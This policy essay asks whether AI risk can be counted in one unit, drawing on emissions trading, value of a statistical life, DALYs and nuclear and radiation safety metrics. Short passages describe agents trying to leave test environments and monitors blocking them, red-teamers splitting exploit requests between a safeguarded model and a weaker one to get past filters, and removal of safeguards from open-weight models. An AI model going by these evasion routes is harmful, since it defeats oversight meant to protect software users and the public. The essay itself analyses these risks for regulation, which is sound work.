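On 23 March 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers and injured about 180. BP's injury rate had been improving, but it mostly reflected everyday accidents such as slips and falls. Handrails and protective boots, which help prevent falls, do not stop a tower from overfilling. In 2007, an independent panel led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that its refineries were safe from major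 accidents.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If a developer halved the number of wrong answers and offensive images its models produce, the incident count would fall. But the lower count would be very weak evidence of whether its agents could break out of a test and attack another company, because different safeguards prevent the two kinds of failure.

| | Cause-side indicators (compute, capability) | Outcome-side indicators (incidents, losses, deaths) |
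|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Available before release, and for compute before training | Available only after harm, often months later |
| Validity | Several uncertain steps away from harm | Measure harm directly, but only the part that people notice and report |
| Attribution | Usually clear who trained the model | Developer, deployer and user may share responsibility |
| Harms that have not yet happened | Can give some warning | Give almost none, apart from near misses |

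Cause-side indicators, such as compute and capability, differ somewhat from leading indicators. They resemble the amount of fuel in a tank, which limits how big an explosion could be, while leading indicators describe the condition of safeguards such as the valves and alarms. A regulator who knew a model's training compute and every benchmark score still wouldn't know whether anyone was reading the logs of what its agents did.

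In 2010, after Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts safety indicators into four tiers. The first two count larger and smaller releases of dangerous material. The third counts occasions when a safety system had to activate, and the fourth covers routine discipline, such as completing maintenance on time. Companies can therefore learn from the many small failures that come before a disaster, provided they count the kinds that can lead to one.

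AI incident databases largely miss that third tier. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near miss, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually isn't. That is reasonable for an archive of harm, but a regulator trying to predict disasters would want to know how often the automatic shutdown was needed.

AI companies could report similar figures, such as how often a monitor blocked an agent from leaving its test environment, or what share of alerts staff reviewed within a day. More blocked attempts might mean worse behaviour, better monitoring or more agents, so the count would still need a measure of exposure. Here, though, the company has that measure, because it knows how many agents it ran and for how long.

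## Does a unit of AI risk mean the same thing in every model, user and deployment?

A company can calculate a failure rate per agent-hour, but agent-hours could serve as a unit of risk only if an hour of one agent's work were about as dangerous as an hour of another's. The same condition applies to FLOPs and to points on a capability index. Carbon dioxide meets it unusually well. Many other pollutants don't, and how regulators have handled them is a better guide to what a unit for AI would need.

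### Pollutants that mix and pollutants that stay put

Economists call CO2 a uniformly mixed pollutant because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. A steelworks can therefore buy permits from a power station any distance away. But burning fuel also releases pollutants that harm people nearby, and the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, warns that older, dirtier plants are more likely to buy permits than to cut emissions. Trading could then create hot spots where those local pollutants build up.

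The damage from a ton of sulphur dioxide depends heavily on where it is emitted. In an article for the Cato Institute, the economists Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated the damage per ton from 10,000 American sources of pollution. They found that sulphur dioxide from large eastern cities did 50 times as much damage as the same amount from the rural West. The US permit market treated every ton alike, so a city power station could buy a rural station's permit and increase the damage without increasing total emissions. If permits were traded in proportion to damage, the city station would need 50 rural permits for each extra ton. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimated that trading ratios based on damage would save $310–940 million a year. Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011), in *The social cost of trading*, doubted that ton-for-ton trading was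 any more efficient than comparable conventional regulation.

Differences in the damage done by each ton matter little if trading doesn't shift emissions towards the places where they do the most harm. TerraDaily's *Emissions Trading Does Not Cause Pollution Hot Spots* reports that a study by Ringquist found very little evidence that the sulphur dioxide market had created hot spots. But Ringquist mainly examined whether poor and minority communities had suffered, and total damage can rise even if they haven't.

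Connecticut counts nitrogen from sewage plants in a unit that adjusts for where it is released. The nitrogen lowers the oxygen in Long Island Sound, mostly at its western end. The Long Island Sound Partnership (2017) explains that the eastern end exchanges more water with the ocean, and that nitrogen released far up a river does less harm than nitrogen released straight into the Sound. State law, which FindLaw reproduces, therefore gives each plant an "equivalency factor", which is the change in oxygen per unit of nitrogen from that plant, divided by the same figure for the area where nitrogen does the most harm. For a plant with a factor of 0.2, 100 pounds of nitrogen count as 20 "equalized pounds". According to the State of Connecticut, the cap in 2017 was 9,148 equalized pounds a day, and the plants discharged 7,620.

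AI risk varies with circumstances even more than sulphur dioxide damage does, and the circumstances change faster. A power station stays where it is for decades, but in an afternoon a developer can change who has access to a model and what it will do for them.

### One model, two products

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned values that make up a model, so their training compute is the same. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted get direct access to it.

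If someone asks Fable for help with a cyberattack, a monitor of the model's internal activity flags the request and a separate model decides whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable is almost exactly as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. Mythos, tested with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic used the same arrangement for an earlier pair of models in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported then that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests passed to it.

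A regulator could give Fable and Mythos separate capability scores, which is an advantage over counting compute. But Fable's score would depend on how well its safeguards hold, and most of the evidence on that comes from Anthropic. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to get exploits out of Fable, and never got a complete one from Fable alone.

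If Anthropic had published the weights, the difference between the two products would probably have disappeared. People can download and modify open-weight models without the developer's oversight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many have already made versions that disable safeguards or specialise in harmful tasks. Ansari adds that modifying a model in this way removes its internal protections, although controls on the platform that runs it can stay in place.

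### Users, tools and targets

Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons depend on who uses the model. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

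A user's skill can raise or lower the risk. A novice has more to learn from the model, but Anthropic's testers found that people who knew how to challenge its advice caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Even experts disagreed about how much the model helped, with two chemistry specialists thinking it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third scoring it zero.

A model's risk also depends on how it is deployed. In a chat window, a model can explain how to break into a network, but if it runs as an agent with tools, it can try to break in itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so a system's risk may not be attributable to any one model.

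An attacker's chances also depend on what defenders have already done. The Firefox flaws that Mythos exploited were already fixed in the browser's next version, and the test left out some of the browser's other defences, so the exploits mainly show what could happen to people who don't update. When Mythos had to find its own flaws in fully patched open-source software, it took control of a program only 17 times from about 830 starting points. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the Firefox test gave Mythos known crashes to work from.

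### The same compute, a hundred times the harm

A simple formula brings these factors together:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × probability × severity)

Exposure is the number of uses a year, probability is the chance that one use leads to harm, and severity is the average size of that harm. The symbol Σ means adding the results for every deployment of the model.

Two hypothetical models, X and Y, are each trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. X's developer keeps it behind safeguards and lets few customers run it as an agent. Y's developer publishes the weights. Some users remove Y's safeguards, which makes harm ten times as likely per use, and people run 100 times as many agent tasks on Y as on X.

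| Deployment | Uses a year | Chance of harm per use | Cost per harm | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X in a chat window | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| X as an agent | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | €1 million | €10,000 |
| Y in a chat window | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | €100,000 | €1 million |
| Y as an agent | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | €1 million | €10 million |

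X's expected harm is €110,000 a year and Y's is €11 million, so a FLOP of Y's training corresponds to 100 times as much expected harm as a FLOP of X's. Counting uses instead of FLOP would hardly help, since the average use causes about one cent of expected harm for X and €1 for Y. If software companies fix the flaws that agents exploit, and the chance of harm per agent task falls by 90% for both models, Y's expected harm drops to €2 million a year without any change to the model.

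### Why the risks don't simply add up

The formula treats each deployment as if it had no effect on the others, which can be badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten systems will fail, and nearly always between 2 and 20. If all the hospitals use copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, there may instead be a 1% chance that every system fails at once. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but neighbouring hospitals can take a hospital's patients only if their own systems are working. If losing that backup makes each failure five times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as large.

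Models from different companies can share flaws as well. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists possible causes, including common base models, overlapping training data, and staff who move between companies. A jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards, might work on several companies' systems before any could respond. Mehta acknowledges that banking needed decades of reporting before regulators could measure such links, and that the equivalent data for AI don't exist yet.

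Systems can also be more dangerous together than apart. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, so adding up 700 separate risks would describe them poorly. Different models can be combined too, as in four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, where testers produced a working exploit by getting harmless-looking pieces from Fable and the critical steps from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable, in which case Fable added almost nothing to the danger.

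Marginal risk is the extra harm a model causes beyond what people could already do without it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and widely available, but finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what people could already do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

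The marginal risks of individual models may not add up to their combined risk. If one model enables €100 million of fraud a year, a second, equally capable model might raise the total to only €105 million, because most fraudsters already have what they need. Withdrawing either model would then reduce fraud by just €5 million, so each has a marginal risk of €5 million. These marginal risks add up to €10 million, but the two models together enable €105 million of fraud. Carbon emissions can be added because a tonne causes about the same warming whether it is emitted first or last.

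Marginal risk is still the natural question when deciding on a single release. But if regulators judge a long series of releases this way, each new model may look harmless beside the one before it while the total danger keeps growing. A model's marginal risk can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is easy to jailbreak, and how later modification can weaken its protections further.

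Some uses of AI reduce harm, so they ought to count as negative. Anthropic sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan customers' code for flaws and suggest fixes. The company also lets Fable look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where it thinks attackers benefit more. In carbon accounting, a tonne that a forest absorbs cancels a tonne emitted anywhere. But fixing a flaw in a bank's software doesn't reduce the risk to a hospital that runs different software.

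### Could a multiplier correct for the differences?

Connecticut's pounds of nitrogen were unequal too, so the state converted them. Christoph proposes a risk multiplier for compute permits that would do something similar. The multiplier would draw on independent evaluations, and a developer with stronger safeguards and lower misuse risk would need fewer permits for the same compute. Without a multiplier, trading could move compute from models like X to models like Y while the total stayed under the cap. Christoph gives no formula or values for the multiplier.

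Mehta does give a formula, modelled on the risk weights that regulators apply to banks' assets. It covers models that AI companies use internally:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is effective training compute, A is a score from 0 to 1 for how autonomously the model operates, and R is a score from 0 to 1 for how many systems and users it could affect. Mehta's invented example has a C of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15. Multiplying them gives about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But A could be between 0.55 and 0.85 and R between 0.10 and 0.25, so the result could be between about 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵. Mehta would base regulation on the upper figure, which puts the model in the strictest tier, above 5 × 10²⁵. This gives companies a good reason to disclose more, because better information narrows the range.

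The formula is less convincing as a unit of risk. It assumes that doubling a model's compute doubles the danger if autonomy and reach stay the same, which nobody has shown. It has no term for the user's skill or the target's defences. Mehta also scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so a model's score would fall whenever a rival built a more autonomous one, though the model was just as dangerous. This would make totals from different years hard to compare, although Mehta sees it as an advantage because the scale keeps up with the industry.

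Mehta expects critics to call the metrics "estimates layered on estimates" that could give false assurance. Mehta replies that pilot exercises should calibrate the metrics and could prove them wrong. All the values are illustrative until then.

Connecticut's factors were much easier to estimate, because they deal with one kind of harm in one body of water and rest on how oxygen responds to nitrogen from plants at fixed locations. An equivalent factor for AI would show how much one kind of harm increases when a particular kind of deployment does one more unit of work. To estimate it, somebody would have to count the uses and harmful outcomes for each kind of deployment, and count them again whenever safeguards or defences changed. Economists disagree about such estimates even for air pollution. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a comment on Muller and Mendelsohn's paper, Fraas and Lutter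 (2012) rejected the paper's conclusion that damage estimates for individual sources were ready for use in regulation.

A factor for a single, narrow harm is more plausible. Testers could measure how often attackers get working exploits from Fable and from Mythos, and a regulator could use the ratio as a discount for Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak when it released Fable 5.1, but it doesn't expect the safeguards to be perfectly robust. A reliable jailbreak could suddenly raise Fable's rate to Mythos's and make the discount invalid, whereas a sewage plant's distance from the western Sound doesn't change.

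## Can bias, misuse, accidents and catastrophe be put on one scale?

A discount for Fable's safeguards would let a regulator compare two products on a single harm, the working exploits that attackers get from them. It wouldn't help the regulator decide whether to worry more about exploits or unfair hiring, because that requires putting different harms on one scale.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a classification from MIT, sorts 1,506 risks from earlier documents into seven domains: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, overreliance on AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. The 24 subdomains include fraud, weapons, inequality and the welfare of AI systems. The domains overlap, so someone who added them up might count the same victims twice. For example, a scam that uses a cloned voice could belong under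 both misinformation and malicious use.

Careful bookkeeping can fix double counting, but it is much harder to find a common unit for a lost job and a lost life. Economists and health researchers have each built a unit that covers some types of harm, but not all.

### Putting a price on risk

US officials convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* defines it as what people would pay for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. If a woman would pay $1,000 to cut her risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, her VSL is $10 million, because 10,000 people like her would together pay that much to prevent one expected death. The figure isn't the price of any particular person's life, since nobody knows which of the 10,000 would have died.

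Most of the evidence for the value of a statistical life comes from wages. Employers have to pay people more to do dangerous jobs, so economists compare jobs with different death rates, try to allow for everything else that affects pay, and estimate how much extra pay goes with the extra risk. The US Department of Transportation found 15 studies that used a complete census of workplace deaths. It averaged nine of them, whose results ran from about $7 million to $13 million in 2012 dollars, and got $9.1 million. One of the studies it left out had a result of $36 million, which it considered implausibly high. Adjusted for prices and incomes, the figure for 2025 is $14.2 million (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, kept up to date).

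A serious injury counts as 10.5% of the value of a statistical life, or about $1.5 million today, and a minor one counts as 0.3%, or about $43,000.

The method assumes that people would pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk. The 2016 guidance warns that this assumption fails when the payment becomes a large part of someone's income. The AI Futures Project's suggested ceiling, which would let a company create an existential risk of 1% a month, is well past that point. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a VSL of $14.2 million would imply that each person would pay $142,000 a month to avoid the risk, which hardly anyone could afford.

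### Counting years of healthy life

Health researchers use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), equal to one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as the number of years the person could otherwise have expected to live. A year of illness counts as a fraction of a DALY, called a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

*The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes the surveys that produced the weights used worldwide. Researchers gave members of the public in nine countries, and volunteers online, pairs of descriptions of people with different conditions, each no more than 35 words long, and asked which person was healthier. The more people agreed, the further apart the two conditions were placed. These answers give the order of the conditions and the distances between them, but don't fix where 0 and 1 lie.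 For that, the researchers asked people to compare the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent disease.

Other teams have repeated the exercise. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* covers 255 conditions in four European countries, and Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, questioned another 3,994 people. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, the weights ran from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal injury at the neck. They correlated well with the global weights, but for 55 of 226 conditions the two differed by more than a factor of two. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, surveyed a poor part of Cape Town because they doubted that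 universal weights represented people there.

People in different countries broadly agree about which conditions are worse, but agree less about how much worse they are. That may be enough to rank conditions, but a total depends on how much weight each condition gets.

Even deaths can rank differently in the two units. Suppose one accident kills three 20-year-olds who could each have expected 65 more years, and another kills four 80-year-olds who could each have expected ten. The US Department of Transportation uses the same VSL at every age, so the second accident is worse in dollars, at $56.8 million against $42.6 million. In DALYs, the first is almost five times as bad, at 195 against 40.

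### Four harms in one table

This hypothetical example has four harms that AI might cause in a year. A hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people, a fraud costs its victims $50 million, an accident kills three people, and a catastrophe that would kill a million people has probability p. The fraud is already measured in dollars, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) converts the deaths to dollars. The rejections have no obvious dollar value, so the example assumes that each applicant loses $4,000 in pay before finding another job.

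| Harm | How it is priced | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 wrongful rejections | $4,000 each | $40 million |
| Fraud | Amount lost | $50 million |
| Three deaths | $14.2 million each | $42.6 million |
| Catastrophe, if p is one in a million | 1 expected death | $14.2 million |
| Catastrophe, if p is one in 100,000 | 10 expected deaths | $142 million |
| Catastrophe, if p is one in 1,000 | 1,000 expected deaths | $14.2 billion |

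The order of the first three harms could easily change. If the rejected applicants lost $6,000 each, the rejections would move from last place to first. In 2016, the department told analysts to try VSLs from $5.4 million to $13.4 million as well as its central figure of $9.6 million. The same proportions today would value the three deaths at between $24 million and $59 million, a range that runs from well below the fraud losses to above them. In DALYs, the rejections and the fraud would count as zero unless they made people ill.

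None of this matters much once p is large. If p is one in a million, the catastrophe ranks last of the four harms. At one in 100,000 it slightly outweighs the other three combined, and at one in 1,000 it is more than 100 times their total. A regulator who believed p was one in 1,000 and wanted to reduce the total across all four would achieve more by cutting p by 1% than by eliminating the hiring errors, the fraud and the accident.

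She couldn't find out which p was right by waiting. The chance of ten years without the catastrophe is about 99% if p is one in 1,000 a year, and 99.999% if p is one in a million. Ten years without it are almost equally likely either way, so estimates of p have to come from models and expert judgement.

If p really is one in 1,000, the catastrophe's 1,000 expected deaths a year are by far the most important item in the table, and it would be a serious mistake for regulators to spend most of the budget on the others. But the total then depends almost entirely on p, and two well-informed people could give estimates of p that differ by a factor of 1,000. Years of work on measuring bias or fraud more accurately would hardly change the total.

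Multiplying by p also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths as equal to 1,000 certain deaths. Many people would call the gamble worse, because a country that loses a million people at once may also lose the hospitals and institutions it needs to recover. Adjusting for that would require another weight, which would make the catastrophe dominate even more.

### What a total leaves out

Imagine two hiring tools that each wrongly reject 10,000 people, at a cost of $4,000 per person. The first makes its mistakes at random, while the second wrongly rejects only women. Both cost $40 million, but the second also discriminates, which most people would say is a further wrong. An economist could add a surcharge for discrimination, but it is hard to say what the surcharge would measure. If it measures what women would pay to avoid discrimination, it depends on how much money they have and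 treats fairness as something they should have to buy.

A total also doesn't show who bears the loss. A $50 million fraud could take $50 from each of a million customers or $50,000 from each of 1,000 pensioners.

The US Department of Transportation uses one national value of a statistical life (VSL), $14.2 million, whatever the victim's income or age. Richer people will pay more for safety, and the department raises the VSL in proportion when typical incomes rise over time. If it applied that rule between people, the death of someone on half the typical income would count for $7.1 million. The department describes its approach as a synthesis of "empirical estimates, practical adaptations, and social policies." Valuing lives equally is one of the social policies, and a good one, but it isn't derived from the wage data used to estimate the VSL.

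Some philosophers doubt that a single scale is possible even in principle. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. For example, you may be unable to say which is worse, 10,000 discriminatory rejections or three deaths. If the two harms were exactly equal, cutting the rejections to 9,900 would make them clearly less bad than the deaths, but you would probably be just as unsure as before. Numbers can't represent that judgement, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

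One answer is that the harms have exact sizes, but you don't know them well enough to notice a change of 1%. The test can't rule that out. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that things can be comparable even when they have no common unit. You can see that a million deaths are worse than one unfair rejection without an exchange rate between them. In closer cases, she thinks two options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If she is right, a regulator can still compare harms sensibly, but can't expect to add them up.

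People have made the same complaint about carbon. Dalsgaard suggests that the most controversial aspect of carbon trading is that carbon might become a universal measure for the environment, the economy and development, which some people regard as separate moral spheres.

### Why people use one scale anyway

Anyone with a budget compares unlike harms, whether or not they write the comparison down. Suppose an official can spend $10 million either on audits that would prevent 5,000 wrongful rejections or on robot tests that would prevent two deaths. If she chooses the robot tests, she treats two deaths as at least as bad as 5,000 rejections. An explicit exchange rate would let others check whether she weighs the two harms the same way next year.

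She doesn't need to fix the rate in advance. The department's guidance describes a break-even calculation, which divides the cost of a rule by the number of deaths it prevents, counting injuries as fractions of a death. A $100 million rule that prevents five expected deaths is worth having only if preventing one death is worth at least $20 million, and officials can then argue whether that is reasonable.

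This is a good reply to anyone who thinks officials can refuse to make such choices, but choosing between two programmes only requires ranking those two. It doesn't provide a scale for other harms, and many separate budget decisions may well imply rates that contradict each other.

Defenders of a common scale can also point out that CO2e is useful even though it depends on a convention, the 100-year horizon. But that convention only determines how to add up heat over time. A common scale for AI would require deciding how to weigh unfair treatment against death, with no physical measurement to limit the answer.

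Leaving a harm unpriced is risky too. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. The EPA explained that its old figures had suggested more certainty than it could justify, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). It would still count the emissions its rules prevented while it considered other techniques. But its assessment of an updated rule still put the cost to industry at roughly $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch.

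Uncertainty is a fair reason to publish a range. If officials have a dollar figure for costs and none for lives, they may end up treating the lives as worth nothing. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Planet Detroit that dropping the estimates would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations". Regulators could likewise end up counting bias and loss of privacy as zero if they priced only the AI harms that have a direct financial cost.

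### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have avoided most of these problems by defining only the catastrophic end of the scale. California's SB 53, which AGORA (2025), in *California SB 53 September 2025*, reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

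- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Because the definition uses "or", legislators don't have to add deaths to dollars. They also don't seem to have chosen the two numbers by calculating equal harm. An earlier draft of the bill, described by the California State Assembly, set the limit at 100 people but had the same billion dollars. New York's RAISE Act also began with 100 people, until legislators replaced its definition with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

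If the two limits represented equal harm, each person would count for about $20 million, which isn't far from the VSL. But the laws count a serious injury the same as a death. At the US Department of Transportation's values, 51 deaths come to about $724 million and 51 serious injuries to only about $76 million.

The amended text published by the New York State Senate adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. Illinois has since adopted a nearly identical definition in a law that takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

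Of the four invented harms, only the catastrophe could qualify. The hiring tool kills nobody and destroys no property, the fraud is a twentieth of the dollar limit, and the accident falls far short of the 50-person limit. The limits apply to a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $50 million would cost $50 billion without any of them qualifying. If a flaw in a widely used medical model killed hundreds of patients at once, that would also fall outside the definition, because an ordinary malfunction isn't on its list of three.

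The definition also gives no number for how likely the harm must be. A one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths sounds "material" and a one-in-a-million chance perhaps doesn't, but the laws leave that decision to developers, officials and eventually courts.

These gaps are partly deliberate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three laws focus narrowly on the most severe potential harms. Under New York's law, the new duties add to those in other laws, so rules against fraud and discrimination still apply. A narrow definition is reasonable for deciding which dangers a company must plan for and report.

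The same numbers may soon also be used to limit when the US government can block an AI model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relays a Politico report on a draft federal law from Anthropic. The government would need a judge's approval to block a model, and could do so only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. Under this law, a model expected to kill 40 people could stay on the market.

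### Several numbers and no total

A regulator could also publish a profile with one line for each kind of harm, without combining them. The table below compares two invented plans for reducing the four harms.

| | No action | Audit hiring tools | Monitor AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraud losses | $50 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| Accidental deaths | 3 | 3 | 2 |
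| Chance of a million deaths | p | p | 0.9p |

Each plan is better than no action on at least one line and worse on none, so anyone should prefer either plan to doing nothing if the costs are acceptable. The profile doesn't show which plan is better. At the earlier prices, the audits save $32 million. Monitoring saves about $26 million if p is one in a million and about $1.4 billion if it is one in 1,000. The profile shows p, but someone who saw only one of those totals wouldn't know that the choice depends on it.

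The more lines a profile has, the less likely it is to show one plan ahead on all of them. If two plans are equally likely to come out ahead on each line, and the lines are unrelated, the chance that one plan or the other wins on all four is one in eight. With a line for each of the MIT classification's 24 subdomains, it is about one in eight million. Real harms tend to rise and fall together, which makes a clear winner more likely, but with a long profile officials will usually still have to make a judgement.

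Analysts can also publish a profile of separate harms alongside a total. The US Department of Transportation tells analysts to state separately the value of preventing deaths and the value of preventing injuries, as well as the two together, partly because the two estimates come from different methods.

Governments can also set a separate limit for each line, such as a maximum rate of wrongful rejections and a maximum p, without deciding how many rejections equal a death. A company that exceeded one limit couldn't make up for it by doing better on another. Many people would welcome that for discrimination and deaths, but it rules out the trading between sources that made a common unit attractive for greenhouse gases.

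## What units do safety-critical industries use for risk?

Several industries have set separate numerical limits for particular kinds of harm for decades, each with its own unit.

| Industry | Unit | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Core damage accidents per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 (US benchmark) |
| Radiation protection | Sievert, a weighted dose | 0.001 a year for a member of the public (US) |
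| Aviation | Catastrophic failures per flight hour | 1 in a billion for each type of failure |
| Chemical plants | A neighbour's yearly chance of death | 1 in a million (Netherlands) |
| Banking | Risk-weighted assets | Capital of at least 8% of the total |

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses two main measures of accident risk, defined in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). Core damage frequency is how often a reactor would lose enough cooling to damage its fuel severely. Large early release frequency is how often a lot of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could get to safety. The benchmarks are 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release, or once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years of one reactor's operation.

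Analysts calculate these frequencies with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failed safeguard and traces the failure back to the broken parts that could have caused it.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses grid power once every 20 years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the core is damaged, and in one in ten of those cases the containment building fails early.

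Core damage: 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year

Large early release: 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1/10 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year

Both results are five times better than the benchmarks, but the calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the chance that the second fails when the first does rises from 2% to about 12%. Core damage frequency then rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and both results miss their benchmarks. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out emergency generators at several reactors.

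In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, an advisory committee proposed a figure of 10⁻⁴ for melting fuel, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025. The commissioners left that figure out of their final safety goals in 1986, which limit harm to people instead, but adopted it as a "very useful" benchmark in 1990. Under the 1986 goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living within a mile of a plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A similar 0.1% limit applies to cancer deaths within ten miles.

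Accidents kill roughly five in 10,000 Americans a year, and the first limit is a thousandth of that, or about one in two million a year. NRC staff chose a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year for large early releases because existing plant studies suggested that it would keep neighbours within that limit. It does so if a neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is no more than about one in 20. EPRI, the electricity industry's research body, finds that recent accident studies show risks well below the limit.

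The goals leave out land contamination, even though the Chernobyl accident contaminated a large area. They also leave out sabotage, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its risk.

The NRC treats the benchmarks as rough limits. Under its guidance on plant modifications, it will normally consider a change that adds less than 10⁻⁶ to core damage frequency without requiring a calculation of the plant's total. A change that adds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ needs evidence that the total is below 10⁻⁴, and the NRC normally won't consider a larger increase. The guidance calls these boundaries approximate, partly because nobody can calculate how much a badly run organisation adds to the risk.

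The world's reactors have had more core damage accidents than the American benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year would imply. Siu and colleagues cite a count of six in 15,400 reactor-years (Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima), compared with about 1.5 expected at the benchmark rate. Counting Fukushima as one event still leaves four. Siu and colleagues object that such counts treat all reactors as interchangeable, although calculated frequencies differ more than tenfold even within the United States.

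That is a good reason not to apply the world average to a particular plant, and many of those reactors never had to meet the American benchmark. But the record includes accidents whose causes analysts overlooked. The first major American study covered fires only superficially, and analysts developed detailed fire models after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. A French study later found that, in some conditions, a reactor at low power or shut down could be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power. An NRC study of five plants advised caution about any calculated frequency below 10⁻⁵.

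The method is more reliable for individual parts. Reactors differ a lot, but pumps and valves of the same type are similar enough for analysts to pool their failure records across plants. They can then use these records to estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened.

### Radiation, the closest parallel to carbon

The sievert converts different kinds of radiation, striking different organs, into one dose. Specialists start with the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays. They multiply this by a factor for the type of radiation, which is 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles, because alpha particles do more biological damage for the same energy. Each organ also has a weight for its share of the overall harm, such as 0.12 for the lungs and 0.01 for the skin, and these weights sum to 1. Specialists multiply each organ's dose by its weight and add up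 the results to get the overall dose in sieverts.

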